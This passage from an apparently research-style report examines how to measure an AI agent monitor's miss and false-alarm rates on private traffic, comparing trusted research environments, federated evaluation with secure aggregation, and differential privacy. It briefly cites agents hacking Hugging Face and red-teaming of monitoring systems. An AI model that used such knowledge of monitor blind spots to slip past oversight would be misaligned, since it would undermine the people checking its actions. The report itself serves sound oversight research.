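A team that trains a better monitor on the missed cases can't count on being allowed to take it out of the environment. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER* warns that attackers may be able to recover personal details from a model trained on protected records, so the model may count as personal data. HIC will consider releasing trained models, but only after its staff have attacked them to see what personal details they can recover.

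### Choosing a host

| Host | What has to move | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Nothing | Enough processors, and the weights stay put | It controls what researchers see |
| University | Transcripts and weights | Independence | Expensive hardware and a tempting target for thieves |
| Statistics office | Transcripts and weights | Experienced output checkers | Systems built for tables, not for large models |
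| Government AI institute | Transcripts, perhaps weights | Existing work with AI companies | A government body would hold private conversations |

The provider is the easiest host to arrange. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on three weeks of deep access to OpenAI, which shows that a company will let outsiders work inside it. Such access still depends on the company's goodwill. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. They were to have two days on OpenAI's premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice because of limitations in the data, according to a passage from the report quoted on LessWrong. OpenAI deserves credit for the extra visits, but a study's contract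 should guarantee the right to a complete sample.

A university or a statistics office would be more independent, but each would have to hold both the transcripts and a very valuable model. The transcripts are the bigger problem. Sending them to another organisation creates a second copy to protect, and in the US it may breach the Stored Communications Act unless users have consented. It could also damage public trust. According to the Bennett Institute, 3 million people opted out of research when the health service tried to collect patients' records in a central database and pass them on.

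Government AI institutes know the technology. Hurel and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models in two years, and that its US counterpart has voluntary testing agreements with developers. But the US body has focused on national security since 2025, and US law is stricter about giving customers' data to the government than to anyone else. Many users would object to either government holding their conversations, whatever the purpose.

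The best arrangement is probably for an independent organisation to run the environment on the provider's own computers. The provider would also supply the sealed monitor. The independent organisation would approve researchers, hold the access keys, check the outputs and publish the log of jobs. OpenSAFELY already works much like this. Its tools are built into the systems of TPP and EMIS, the main private companies that manage doctors' records in England. The provider could still tamper with the traffic before it entered the sample, so the independent organisation would need other ways to detect that.

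### Time, cost and the five measurements

Most of the delay comes before the analysis starts. Fajtl and colleagues needed between 96 and 460 days from inviting a company to having its software installed and verified. Packaging the software took an average of 121 days and checking it another 101. On that schedule, a provider could replace its monitor before the test results are ready.

A permanent environment would let later versions of the monitor reuse the same packaging and contracts. Fajtl and colleagues recommend one in the cloud, which they think would have avoided many of their technical problems. The researchers would need to add new sessions regularly, because users' work changes and because a provider that learned from each round of results could tune its monitor to the old sample.

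Output checking is a small part of the wait. According to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025), most of OpenSAFELY's checks take under 30 minutes, and researchers usually hear back within a week. Rewritten cases would take longer to check because a checker has to compare each one with its original.

The main costs are the processors, about a year of skilled labelling, and the staff who run the environment. A provider that hosts the test already has the processors. Someone other than the provider should pay the reviewers if their verdicts are to be credible.

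| Measurement | Could a trusted research environment measure it? |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Yes, precisely |
| Miss rate on known harms | Yes, and reviewers can confirm each case |
| Miss rate on all harms | Yes, to within several percentage points, if the study also estimates what the judge overlooks |
| Coverage | Only with a full log of traffic, since a sample may leave out whatever the monitor never read |
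| Variation | Yes for false alarms; for misses, only between a few large groups |

If a customer's contract forbids the provider to share its sessions, none of these measurements can be made on them until the customer agrees. Some of these customers, such as hospitals and banks, may never let a transcript leave their own systems, even for a research environment this secure.

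## Running the monitor where the data are held

A hospital that never lets transcripts leave its systems could still run a monitor on them and report how well the monitor performed. In federated evaluation, researchers send the same monitor to every organisation that holds suitable data. Each organisation, or site, tests the monitor on its own sessions and returns only the scores.

The method suits agents because deployers hold much of the relevant traffic and, unlike the provider, can usually examine it without anyone else's permission. Gusto has already counted auto mode's denials in its own session transcripts, so at least some deployers keep the records a test would need.

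### How evaluation differs from training

Most research on federated methods is about training models, and is usually called federated learning. Each site trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends the changes in the model's weights to a central server. The server averages the changes, sends out the updated model and repeats the process, sometimes thousands of times.

Those changes can reveal private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word. Some of its weights change only if the user typed a particular word, so anyone who inspects the changes can tell which words the user typed recently.

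An evaluation doesn't change the monitor, and each site sends back a few counts. *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf* (Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues, 2023) notes that such results generally carry orders of magnitude less information than changes to a model's weights. The test can also run without a network connection, which makes it easier for a site to see exactly what it is about to send.

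### From a shared definition to four counts

A test of an agent monitor could work like this:

1. The researchers and the sites agree in writing what counts as harmful, how to sample sessions and which results may leave.
2. The researchers package the monitor, an AI judge and the scoring software so that they run the same way everywhere, and rehearse on public coding sessions.
3. Each site draws a random sample of its agents' actions and runs the monitor on them.
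4. The site's reviewers label all the flagged actions, plus any unflagged ones that the judge finds suspicious, without knowing the monitor's verdicts.
5. Software at the site compares labels with verdicts and produces four counts: harmful actions caught, harmful actions missed, false alarms, and harmless actions correctly passed. The site checks the counts and sends them.
6. The researchers add up each count across the sites and calculate the error rates.

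Step 4 takes the most resources, but logs cannot replace it because the share of actions a monitor blocks is not its error rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes this about a guardrail for agents in production.

Splitting the work among many sites makes it manageable. Measuring the invented month's 17% miss rate to within five percentage points takes about 2.2 million actions. If twenty deployers supplied 110,000 each, every site would have about 560 actions to label, which would take reviewers roughly 95 hours at ten minutes per action. Each site would find about 11 harmful actions, including two the monitor missed. That is too few to estimate a miss rate at any one site, but together the sites would have about 220 harmful actions.

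Local reviewers can also find out things that a transcript doesn't record, such as whether a colleague had agreed that a folder could be deleted, whereas outsiders in a trusted research environment would have to guess.

### Adding up counts that nobody else sees

A company may not want even the researchers to know how many of its agents' harmful actions went undetected. With secure aggregation, which Bonawitz and colleagues developed for training models, the researchers learn the total across companies and nothing else about each company's count.

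Suppose sites A, B and C have 4, 9 and 24 misses. Each pair privately agrees on a random number, which one site adds to its count and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 500, A and C on 210, and B and C on 830.

| Site | Misses | Random numbers | What the site sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +500, +210 | 714 |
| B | 9 | −500, +830 | 339 |
| C | 24 | −210, −830 | −1,016 |
| Total | 37 | 0 | 37 |

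The random numbers cancel, so the total is correct. In the real protocol, the arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so a masked count looks like any other number.

If site C's computer fails before it sends anything, A and B's numbers add up to 1,053, because the random numbers they shared with C no longer cancel. To allow for this, each site splits its secrets into pieces beforehand and gives them to the other sites. If a site drops out, enough of its pieces can be combined to reconstruct what it would have cancelled. But a server could pretend that C had dropped out, collect the pieces and unmask C's count when it arrived. Each site therefore adds a second random number of its own. The other sites will help the server remove either the shared random numbers or this second one from a site's number, but not both.

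The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the participants. The computation it requires grows with the square of their number, which in practice limited Google's version to groups of a few hundred, according to *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019). That limit is inconvenient when the participants are phones, but a few hundred is more than enough for a study of companies.

### Brain scans at 32 institutions

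MedPerf, a platform for testing medical AI, is the best-documented precedent. For each test, a committee defines the medical task and supplies software that prepares the data and calculates the scores. Hospitals download this software along with the models, run everything locally and approve the results before uploading them to MedPerf's server, which holds no patient data.

*Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) reports the platform's main test so far. Thirty-two institutions on six continents ran 41 models that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. The top models scored similarly at any one institution, but scores varied much more between institutions. The top-ranked model usually matched the experts' outlines closely, yet it failed on some individual scans, even at hospitals that had contributed training data. *Google Cloud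 & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one model in this line of research was 95% accurate at one institution and 63% at another.

The failures were harder to explain, because Zenk and colleagues could examine only those on scans that the organisers held centrally, and privacy concerns often prevented them from getting further details about patients. A monitor study would have the same problem, so each site would need to describe the monitor's misses in agreed categories.

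Running all 41 models on 100 patients took 86 hours on a single graphics processor, but setting up the software took several weeks. Much of that time went on log files, emails and video calls about faults that the organisers could not see for themselves. Five institutions ran only some of the models because of technical problems. Even so, the approach has grown. MLCommons, the consortium that created MedPerf, reports that 51 institutions had joined a follow-up study by August 2024. Agent transcripts would probably take more preparation than scans, because each deployer connects its agents to different tools.

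### Tests on people's own devices

Apple and Google have run federated evaluations on a much larger scale, using phones as the sites. A coding agent on a developer's laptop could be tested in a similar way, if the developer agreed.

Apple's main difficulty was getting labels. When a phone suggests an app, the right answer is soon available, because the user opens one. Checking dictation would require a correct transcript of what the user said. Paulik, Seigel and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*, rejected users' own corrections as a source of labels, because they cover only the mistakes that users noticed and fixed. Complaints about agents likewise cover only the mistakes that users noticed and reported.

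Apple instead used a second model to estimate how likely each word was to be right. On 3,654 requests with human transcripts, the estimated error rate was 12.1% and the true rate was 12.0%. On users' devices, the estimate settled at about 13%. Apple traced the gap to its human-transcribed set, from which it had removed recordings that contained only background noise. An error of one percentage point hardly matters for dictation, but it would be much larger than the rate of harms in the invented month.

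The devices were not a random sample either, because their owners had opted in and the tests ran only when a device was idle, charging and on an unmetered network.

An average can hide differences between users. *Federated Evaluation of On-device Personalization* (Wang, Mathews and colleagues, 2019) used results from hundreds of thousands of phones to test a Google keyboard that adapts to each user. One way of adapting it improved accuracy less on average than another (1.5 percentage points against 1.8), but gave more users a gain of over two points (39% against 29%). Some settings made the keyboard worse for many users, which Google could see because it plotted how results varied between users as well as averaging them.

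### Language models and agents since 2025

No published study appears to have used federated evaluation to test an agent monitor on private traffic. Recent federated work on language models mostly concerns training. For example, *FlowerTune* (2025) compares ways of fine-tuning them on distributed data. However, *FedMentor* (2025), a study of models for mental health, reports the share of safe replies for each participant as well as overall.

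*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) is closer to the subject. It trains a guard to detect unsafe behaviour in groups of agents without pooling the records of the companies that run them. But its tests use existing research datasets, including 2,000 episodes from the Agent-SafetyBench benchmark, so they provide little evidence about real companies' traffic or how their staff would label it.

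Google has already used a language model to judge private transcripts. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system. Recorder, Google's voice-recording app, sends encrypted transcripts to secure hardware that hides them from Google. According to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, a small model there sorts the transcripts by topic, and only totals with added noise leave the hardware. The system can also run a model that rates the app's summaries. It is a variant of federated evaluation, since the transcripts leave the phone. A monitor test could use the same design, with the model in the secure hardware judging agent sessions and comparing its answers with the monitor's verdicts.

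### A pooled rate can hide a failing site

Suppose three companies test the same monitor.

| Site | Harmless actions | False-alarm rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6,000,000 | 0.2% | 12,000 |
| B | 3,000,000 | 0.6% | 18,000 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 2% | 20,000 |
| All | 10,000,000 | 0.5% | 50,000 |

The pooled false-alarm rate of 0.5% is close to the 0.4% that Anthropic published for auto mode. But the monitor interrupts harmless work ten times as often at site C as at site A, and site C accounts for 40% of the false alarms with only a tenth of the actions. With secure aggregation, the researchers would see only the pooled figures in the bottom row, so they would miss this difference between sites.

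They also have to weight the sites correctly. If each site tested the same number of harmless actions and the researchers added the counts, the rate would be 0.93%, which is the average across sites rather than the 0.5% average across actions. Either can be useful, but the researchers should state in the protocol which one they will report.

Secure aggregation can reveal some of the variation between sites. Each site could send a row with one entry for each range of false-alarm rates, entering 1 for the range that contains its own rate, such as "above 1%", and 0 for the others. The total would show that one site has a high rate without naming it. The other sites could nearly guess which one it was if only three took part, but not if thirty did. Sites could also split their counts by type of work, which might show that the false alarms come from database administration. This would give the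 developer more information, but a category for banking work would identify a bank if it were the only one taking part.

It seems better to treat the two kinds of error differently. A high false-alarm rate is mostly due to the monitor and does little harm to a company's reputation, so sites could show their rates to the researchers, who would publish them without naming the sites. A count of missed harms is far more embarrassing, and with about two misses per site, it is too small to interpret on its own. Researchers would therefore lose little if the sites' counts were added securely, revealing only the total.

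### When sites label differently

All sites have to use the same definition of "harmful". Two sites whose agents do identical work might each have 100 clearly harmful actions, of which the monitor misses 10, and 50 ambiguous ones, such as deleting remote branches after a request to "clean up old branches", of which it misses 30. If only the first site counts the ambiguous actions as harmful, its miss rate is 27% and the second site's is 10%. Adding their counts gives 20%, which is wrong under either definition.

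Written rules will not settle every case, so before the study starts, reviewers at all the sites should label the same hundred or so public cases, perhaps including the shared incident cases that sector bodies could distribute. Because these cases are public, the researchers can see the labels and retrain the reviewers at any site whose labels differ clearly from the others'.

Labelling mistakes are also a problem. After the brain tumour test, one of the organisers inspected scans from 1,201 patients that 16 institutions were able to share, and found major errors in the reference labels of 125. In 43 cases, somebody had mistaken blood for tumour. Leaving out the faulty cases did not significantly change the results, but such errors would matter more in a search for rare misses. If reviewers wrongly labelled 1% of the roughly 2,200 harmless actions that the judge picked out, they would add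 22 false misses to the 37 real ones.

Zenk and colleagues also found an easy way to look for bad labels. They ranked the cases by how well a strong model agreed with the human labels, and the fifth with the lowest agreement contained more than half of the major errors. Sites in a monitor study could recheck the cases where their reviewers and the AI judge disagreed. They should also recheck a random sample of the cases where the two agreed, or every correction will move the labels closer to the judge's.

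### What totals reveal, and what they conceal

An exact total can sometimes reveal every count behind it, as *Secure Aggregation with an Oblivious Server* (2023) points out. If sites A and B share their counts of 4 and 9 misses, they can subtract both from the total of 37 and learn that C had 24. *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020) acknowledges that when all participants but one collude, they can always work out the last one's number. If the researchers repeat the test on the same month without C, the total falls to 13, and anyone who sees both totals can calculate C's count without colluding. A total of zero also reveals that no site had any misses.

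The small counts may reveal information about individuals as well as companies. If a site with two payroll workers reports that the monitor missed one harm in payroll work, their colleagues may guess whose session it was.

Researchers can reduce these risks by fixing the list of sites and questions in advance, releasing each total once, and refusing to combine fewer than perhaps ten sites. Adding random noise to the returned counts protects more generally against subtraction.

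Secrecy also makes cheating easier. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol assumes that the participants follow it honestly. If site C reported 2,000 false alarms instead of 20,000, the pooled rate would drop from 0.5% to 0.32%, and researchers who saw only the total would have no reason to suspect C. A site might do this to avoid embarrassment, or because nobody had time to label the sample properly. The researchers could put invented sessions with known answers into the package and have each site return those results openly, which would catch a site that never ran the monitor but not one that ran it and then altered the real counts. Secure hardware can prove that a site ran the right program, though the site could still feed it false sessions.

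### Protecting the monitor

If a monitor is sent to twenty companies, any of them could copy it. Karargyris and colleagues acknowledge that sending models out carries its own risk, and MedPerf has largely left model owners to protect themselves. Its planned standard terms would forbid participants from reverse-engineering a model.

Deployers could test a provider's own monitor by sending their sampled sessions to the provider's servers, since the provider's model already processed those sessions when the agent ran. If the existing contract covers the extra use and the provider keeps no copies, nobody new sees the data. Testing another company's monitor this way would give the data to a new recipient.

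Secure hardware can also keep both the data and the model private. Since August 2026, MedPerf has been able to run on a Google Cloud service that, Mitchell reports, hides the patient data and the model's code from the participants and from Google. The same month, Google DeepMind's *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model that hides the questions from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. So a company's language model can run on such hardware, although the pilot uses benchmarks rather than people's sessions.

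As in a trusted research environment, the package should accept only the agreed sample, so that a site cannot probe the monitor for weaknesses.

### Each site's legal position

Keeping transcripts with the deployers removes the largest legal obstacles. The deployers don't disclose any communications to the researchers, which avoids the main difficulty under the US Stored Communications Act, and they don't have to send European users' sessions abroad.

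Under the GDPR, each site still needs its own legal basis for running the monitor and labelling sessions, and a further ground for sensitive data. A deployer probably has a legitimate interest in checking whether its safeguards work. It also has duties to its employees, whose sessions colleagues may end up reading, and in Germany it may need its works council's agreement. An accounting firm would have to check its contracts with clients.

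Researchers may have duties even if they never see a transcript. In a 2018 case about Facebook fan pages, the EU's Court of Justice held that a page's operator shared responsibility for processing visitors' data, even though the operator received only anonymous statistics. Researchers who decide what every site measures could be in a similar position. The study agreement should therefore specify who informs the people whose data are used and who answers their requests.

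The returned counts may also be personal data if they cover a group as small as the two-person payroll team, but a total from twenty companies will almost never identify anyone.

Karargyris and colleagues say that hospitals often need several months to negotiate a data-sharing agreement. MedPerf addresses this with a standard agreement that relies on the platform's built-in safeguards. A group of deployers could also use a standard agreement. Karargyris and colleagues add that no technical design should fully replace legal obligations.

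### What federated evaluation can measure

| Measurement | Could federated evaluation measure it? |
|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | Yes, precisely, both overall and at each site |
| Miss rate on known harms | Yes, including incidents that companies would not share individually |
| Miss rate on all harms | Yes, to within several percentage points, if sites label alike and the study estimates what the judge overlooks |
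| Coverage | Yes, if deployers keep logs that don't depend on the monitor |
| Variation | Yes for false alarms; for misses, only between large groups of sites |

A deployer can count actions that the provider's logs might omit, because the deployer's code repository or database records a deletion even if the provider's monitor was not running.

The results cover only the companies that take part, and those with the worst problems may decline, as in the eye-screening test. Consumer sessions would also be missing unless the provider joined as a site or users ran the test on their own devices.

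Some harms also cross from one company to another. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents from different organisations work together, none of the organisations sees enough to evaluate the whole system. If a supplier's agent sends a wrong bank account number and the customer's agent pays it, each company's transcript may look harmless. If each company labels only its own sessions, both would then record that the monitor was right to let the action through.

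## Publishing results under differential privacy

Every way of testing monitors on private traffic ends with someone publishing a few numbers, and exact numbers can expose people through subtraction. If a provider corrected its count of harms the monitor missed from 170 to 169 after one user deleted their account, anyone who knew who had left could conclude that an agent did something harmful in that person's session. Differential privacy prevents such deductions by adding random noise to the published numbers.

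### The definition

Imagine two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular user and the other doesn't. A method of publishing results is differentially private if every result it might produce is nearly as likely with one dataset as with the other. In the standard notation, which Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, also use, a method *M* satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if

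Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

for every such pair of datasets *D* and *D′* and every set of results *S*. Here exp(ε) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power epsilon. Delta is a small extra allowance, often around one in a million, and the simplest methods set it to zero.

A smaller epsilon means more privacy and more noise. If an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain user is in the data, differential privacy with delta at zero limits how far the published results can raise that probability. It also limits how many people in the data an attacker can correctly identify while mistaking 5% of those outside it for members.

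| Epsilon | A 50% suspicion can rise to at most | People in the data whom the attacker can identify, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

These limits hold even against an attacker who knows everybody else's data. Most real attackers know far less and would do worse.

### How much noise a count needs

The amount of noise depends on the result's sensitivity, which is the most that adding or removing one user could change the result. The Laplace mechanism adds random noise from a symmetric distribution that peaks at zero. The distribution's scale, *b*, is the sensitivity divided by ε. The probability of publishing a given number falls by a factor of exp(1/*b*) for each unit of distance from the true result. Adding or removing a user moves the true result by at most the sensitivity, so it changes any probability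 by at most a factor of exp(ε), as differential privacy requires. The noise is between about −3*b* and 3*b* in 95% of draws.

Suppose each user can add at most 100 actions to a count in the invented month, and epsilon is 1. The noise then has a scale of 100 and stays within about 300 in 95% of draws. The published count for the 39,996 false alarms would usually fall between 39,700 and 40,300, which puts the false-alarm rate between 0.397% and 0.403%. The cap would have almost no effect on the count, because at a 0.4% rate a user would need about 25,000 harmless actions to cause 100 false alarms.

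The same noise makes the count of 170 misses unreliable. The published count could easily fall anywhere from −130 to 470, and it would be negative about one time in eleven.

### Capping what each user contributes

Without a cap on how much each user can add to a published count, no amount of noise would be enough, because a single automated account might run a million actions. Misses need a much lower cap than false alarms. Suppose 100 users had one miss each and 10 others had seven each, for a total of 170 misses.

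| Most misses counted per user | Misses counted | Noise in 95% of draws, epsilon 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Within 3 |
| 3 | 130 | Within 9 |
| 5 | 150 | Within 15 |
| 7 | 170 | Within 21 |
| 100 | 170 | Within 300 |

A cap of one gives a precise count of users who had at least one miss, rather than a count of misses. A cap of seven would be best here, but researchers can't know that before they see the data, and choosing the cap from the data can itself reveal something about a user. Cheu and colleagues, who built Google's system for analysing transcripts in secure hardware, describe an attacker who mixes Alice's record with 99 fabricated ones, arranged so that the chosen cap depends entirely on her data.

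Their system therefore picks its caps under differential privacy too. It sets aside a random part of the data, estimates the 83rd percentile of how much each person contributes, and uses that as the cap for the rest of the data. This works well for ordinary usage statistics. But in the example above, 91% of the affected users had a single miss, so the 83rd percentile is one, and a cap of one would leave out 60 of the 170 misses.

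For a miss rate, it would be better to pick one harmful action at random from each affected user and record whether the monitor caught it. If the 1,000 harmful actions came from 800 users, the result might be 660 caught and 140 missed, each with noise of about 3, so the published miss rate would be close to 17.5%. This rate weights affected users equally, so it could differ from the rate across actions if the misses were concentrated among heavy users.

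Uneven sampling makes rare misses easier to find, but it also increases the noise needed to protect users. If one miss from the low-risk group stands for almost 1,000 in the estimate, one user can change the estimate by that much. The noise must be large enough to hide that change, and could reach 3,000. Keeping the sample secret reduces the noise required, but not by enough to distinguish a count of 170 from the noise.

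### Users, actions and companies

Differential privacy protects the unit by which the two datasets in its definition differ. If they differ by one action, every count has a sensitivity of one and needs little noise, but the protection for a person is much weaker. Someone with 100 actions in a count, each protected at an epsilon of 1, has a guarantee of only 100 for all of them together, which is too high to meaningfully limit what the count can reveal about that person.

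User-level differential privacy gives weaker protection to people who appear in several users' sessions. A patient whose emails appear in five doctors' sessions could affect the results through all five accounts, so a user-level epsilon of 1 becomes 5 for that patient.

Hiding a company's contribution is even harder than hiding a user's. In the federated example, three companies had 4, 9 and 24 misses. User-level noise of 3 on the total of 37 would do little to hide the third company's 24. Hiding that company completely would mean counting up to 24 misses per company and adding noise of up to 72, about twice the total. A study of a few companies should probably protect users with noise and the companies themselves with secure aggregation and a contract.

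### How repeated releases use up the budget

Privacy losses add up across releases. If one release has an epsilon of 1 and another, drawn from the same people's data, has an epsilon of 2, their combined epsilon is at most 3. A study therefore sets a privacy budget, a total epsilon that all its releases must share. Even the false-alarm rate needs two counts, false alarms and harmless actions, so releasing each with an epsilon of 1 would use 2 of the budget. With a cap of 10,000 actions per user, the count of harmless actions would be within about 30,000 of the true 10 million.

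Weekly reports use up the privacy budget quickly. At an epsilon of 1 a week, a regular user's total epsilon reaches 52 in a year. Keeping the year's total to 1 would leave about 0.02 for each week. Even with a cap of one miss per user, the noise could reach 156 on a weekly count of about 40. A single annual figure would be far more accurate, with noise of about 36 on roughly 2,000 misses if it counted up to 12 misses per user.

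*Lowering the cost of anonymization*, a thesis on deploying differential privacy, finds that the few known practical attacks don't seem immediately applicable to such long-running releases. It leaves open how to bridge the gap between formal guarantees and feasible attacks. A provider that resets the budget every month may therefore be taking a small risk, but it should disclose that it resets the budget.

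Reporting results by subgroup uses no extra privacy budget if each user appears in only one subgroup. If the study picks one miss per affected user and sorts the misses by product, the noise on each of twenty products stays within about 3, so a product with eight misses would have a rough but usable figure. If each user could count once in every product, the noise would be twenty times larger. Separate tables by product, country and customer type would have to share the privacy budget, since every user appears in all of them.

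More careful accounting can give a lower total epsilon when there are many small releases. A thousand releases with an epsilon of 0.01 each add up to 10 by simple addition. If the study accepts a delta of one in a million, a standard theorem gives a total of about 1.8.

### Google's summaries of chatbot use

Urania does a similar job to Anthropic Insights but adds a formal guarantee. It works roughly as follows:

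1. A language model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A differentially private algorithm finds the centres of groups of similar conversations.
3. Urania adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that then fall below a minimum.
4. The model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
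5. A model writes the group's description from those keywords alone.

The last model never receives a conversation, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well it leaves out private details. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and checked how many of the topics from a non-private version it preserved. The totals below add the epsilons for finding groups, counting keywords, measuring group sizes and choosing the keyword list.

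| Total epsilon | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. An AI judge still preferred the private descriptions in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but it rated each version below 1.4 out of 5 on average. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the private system put the conversation under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology".

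The team also tested, with an epsilon of 21, whether the descriptions revealed that a sensitive conversation was in the data. Urania scored 0.53 and the non-private version 0.58, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Chance could explain that difference because there were only 200 runs, so the case for Urania depends on its mathematical guarantee.

Urania's privacy guarantee covers single conversations, and Liu and colleagues call extending it to all of a user's conversations an open problem. Urania also loses information about small groups, which matters especially for a monitor study because rare failures form small groups. Researchers could reduce this loss by writing the list of failure types in advance, which uses none of the privacy budget.

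Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, applied Urania to 2.1 million real conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. The privacy guarantee covered a single conversation, with a total epsilon of at most 0.04. They sorted the conversations into roughly 800 groups without looking at any prompts or images, and excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. The noise prevented precise comparisons of the language people used in different kinds of request.

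Random sampling probably helps explain such a low epsilon. If a study keeps each conversation with a probability of 1 in 100 and nobody learns which ones it kept, a calculation with an epsilon of 1.6 on the sample has an overall epsilon of about 0.04. Sampling preserves broad patterns well, but a 1% sample of the invented month would contain only one or two of the 170 misses.

Even good summaries would not give a miss rate, which requires a count of harmful actions broken down by whether they were flagged. *SHIP* (2026), which compares five differentially private methods including Urania, notes that earlier work mostly releases each attribute separately. In the invented month, separate totals of 40,826 flagged actions and 1,000 harmful ones could mean anywhere from zero to 1,000 misses.

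### Private insights in secure hardware

Google Research reports a user-level guarantee with an epsilon of 1 for the noisy topic totals from its Recorder app. But according to Cheu and colleagues, the system treats each upload as a separate unit, so the guarantee is user-level only if each user uploads once in the period covered. They say anyone who wants weekly protection for each user must schedule uploads accordingly, and they plan to let the system regroup uploads by user.

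The service that holds the decryption keys also enforces the privacy budget. It records which uploads an analysis has already used and releases results only within a limit fixed before the upload. An operator who restarted the service to wipe that record would also lose the keys. Analysts can change the question they ask the model as often as they like, because the privacy guarantee comes from the noise added when the answers are counted.

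A monitor study using this system would have to set the caps by hand, because the automatic caps could discard many of the misses.

### The Facebook URLs dataset

Facebook used differential privacy to share data with outside researchers well before AI companies did. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes its dataset of web addresses that people shared between January 2017 and August 2019, and actions such as likes and clicks. An address was included only if its number of public shares, plus Laplace noise with a scale of 5, was above 100. If each user counts once, that step has an epsilon of 0.2. An address with 85 shares would be included about 2.5% of the time.

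Facebook and its research partners added no noise to the addresses themselves, which they treated as public because users had already shared them openly. Agent transcripts have no comparable public part.

### Dropping small groups instead

Many companies and research environments withhold small counts. The remaining figures are exact, readers understand the rule immediately, and nobody has to choose an epsilon. Some evidence also supports this practice, since the outside audit of Anthropic's published groups failed to identify any users.

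But a minimum group size doesn't guarantee any limit on what someone can deduce. Anthropic gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in three categories. If 70% are in one category and 29% in another, a single conversation must be in the third. Cheu and colleagues point out that fabricated inputs can also push a small group over the minimum. Annamalai and colleagues, including Kairouz, who also worked on both Google systems, extracted private details from their own copy of Anthropic's tool. They argue that more safeguards of this kind won't be enough without a formal guarantee.

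For false alarms, a minimum group size is probably enough, because the groups are large and a study publishes few tables. For misses, a rule that removes every count under ten would delete a product's count of eight, whereas adding noise of about 3 would leave a usable figure. Differential privacy can therefore preserve more information about rare harms than suppression does, if the study counts each user at most once and publishes a single table.

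### What noise cannot fix

Differential privacy is applied after someone has found and labelled the harmful actions, so the noise it adds doesn't correct for actions that reviewers overlooked or an AI judge mislabelled. If reviewers found only 30 of the 170 harmful actions the monitor missed, the published figure would be about 30, even with a strong privacy guarantee.

Differential privacy doesn't usually protect transcripts from the people who analyse them, because the usual method adds noise only at the end, and reviewers in a research environment still read real sessions. Local differential privacy instead adds noise on each user's device before anything leaves it, but the noise from all the devices adds up. If a million users each sent a randomised yes or no about whether they had a miss, with an epsilon of 1, the estimated total could be off by about 1,900.

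The noise also doesn't show that the data are genuine. Researchers later found that Facebook had left users out of its dataset, which the noise could not have revealed. A provider could even draw the noise ten times and publish the lowest count. With a noise scale of 100, that count would typically be about 200 too low, and readers couldn't tell.

### Synthetic transcripts

A provider could also train a model on real sessions under differential privacy and publish synthetic transcripts from the model. The training limits each user's influence on the model and adds noise. The provider can then generate any number of transcripts without using more of the privacy budget.

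The synthetic text may still differ from real sessions. *DP-RFT* (2026) shows synthetic versions of meeting transcripts and WildChat conversations, some made with an epsilon of 1. In one original transcript, a project manager works through an agenda amid coughs and unfinished sentences. A comparison method with no privacy noise turned the meeting into an angry speech that opens "Ladies and Gentlemen". Such changes could spoil a test because a monitor's verdict often depends on exactly how a user phrased a request.

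Rare harmful sequences are unlikely to appear in the transcripts the model generates, because the method is designed to hide what only one person did. Suppose a model trained without a certain user's sessions would write a particular kind of failure in one transcript per million. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, adding those sessions could raise the rate to at most about 2.7 per million.

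Urania's rule for choosing keywords gives an idea of how common a pattern must be to be published. With an epsilon of 1, a delta of one in a million and one keyword per conversation, a word has to appear in about 15 conversations before the rule is more likely than not to release it. The 170 misses may include only a few patterns that common.

*AlignDP* (2025) proposes treating rare events in AI logs separately. Its method releases the event itself but obscures how often it happens, under a different and less familiar guarantee. A developer might learn that a type of failure exists, but calculating a miss rate requires the frequency that the method hides.

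Synthetic transcripts are better for rehearsing a study than for measuring how often a monitor misses harmful actions. Researchers could use them instead of random dummy records to test their code. A provider might also use them to roughly estimate its monitor's false-alarm rate, if it first checked that the monitor flags real and synthetic harmless actions equally often.

### How a regulator would read epsilon

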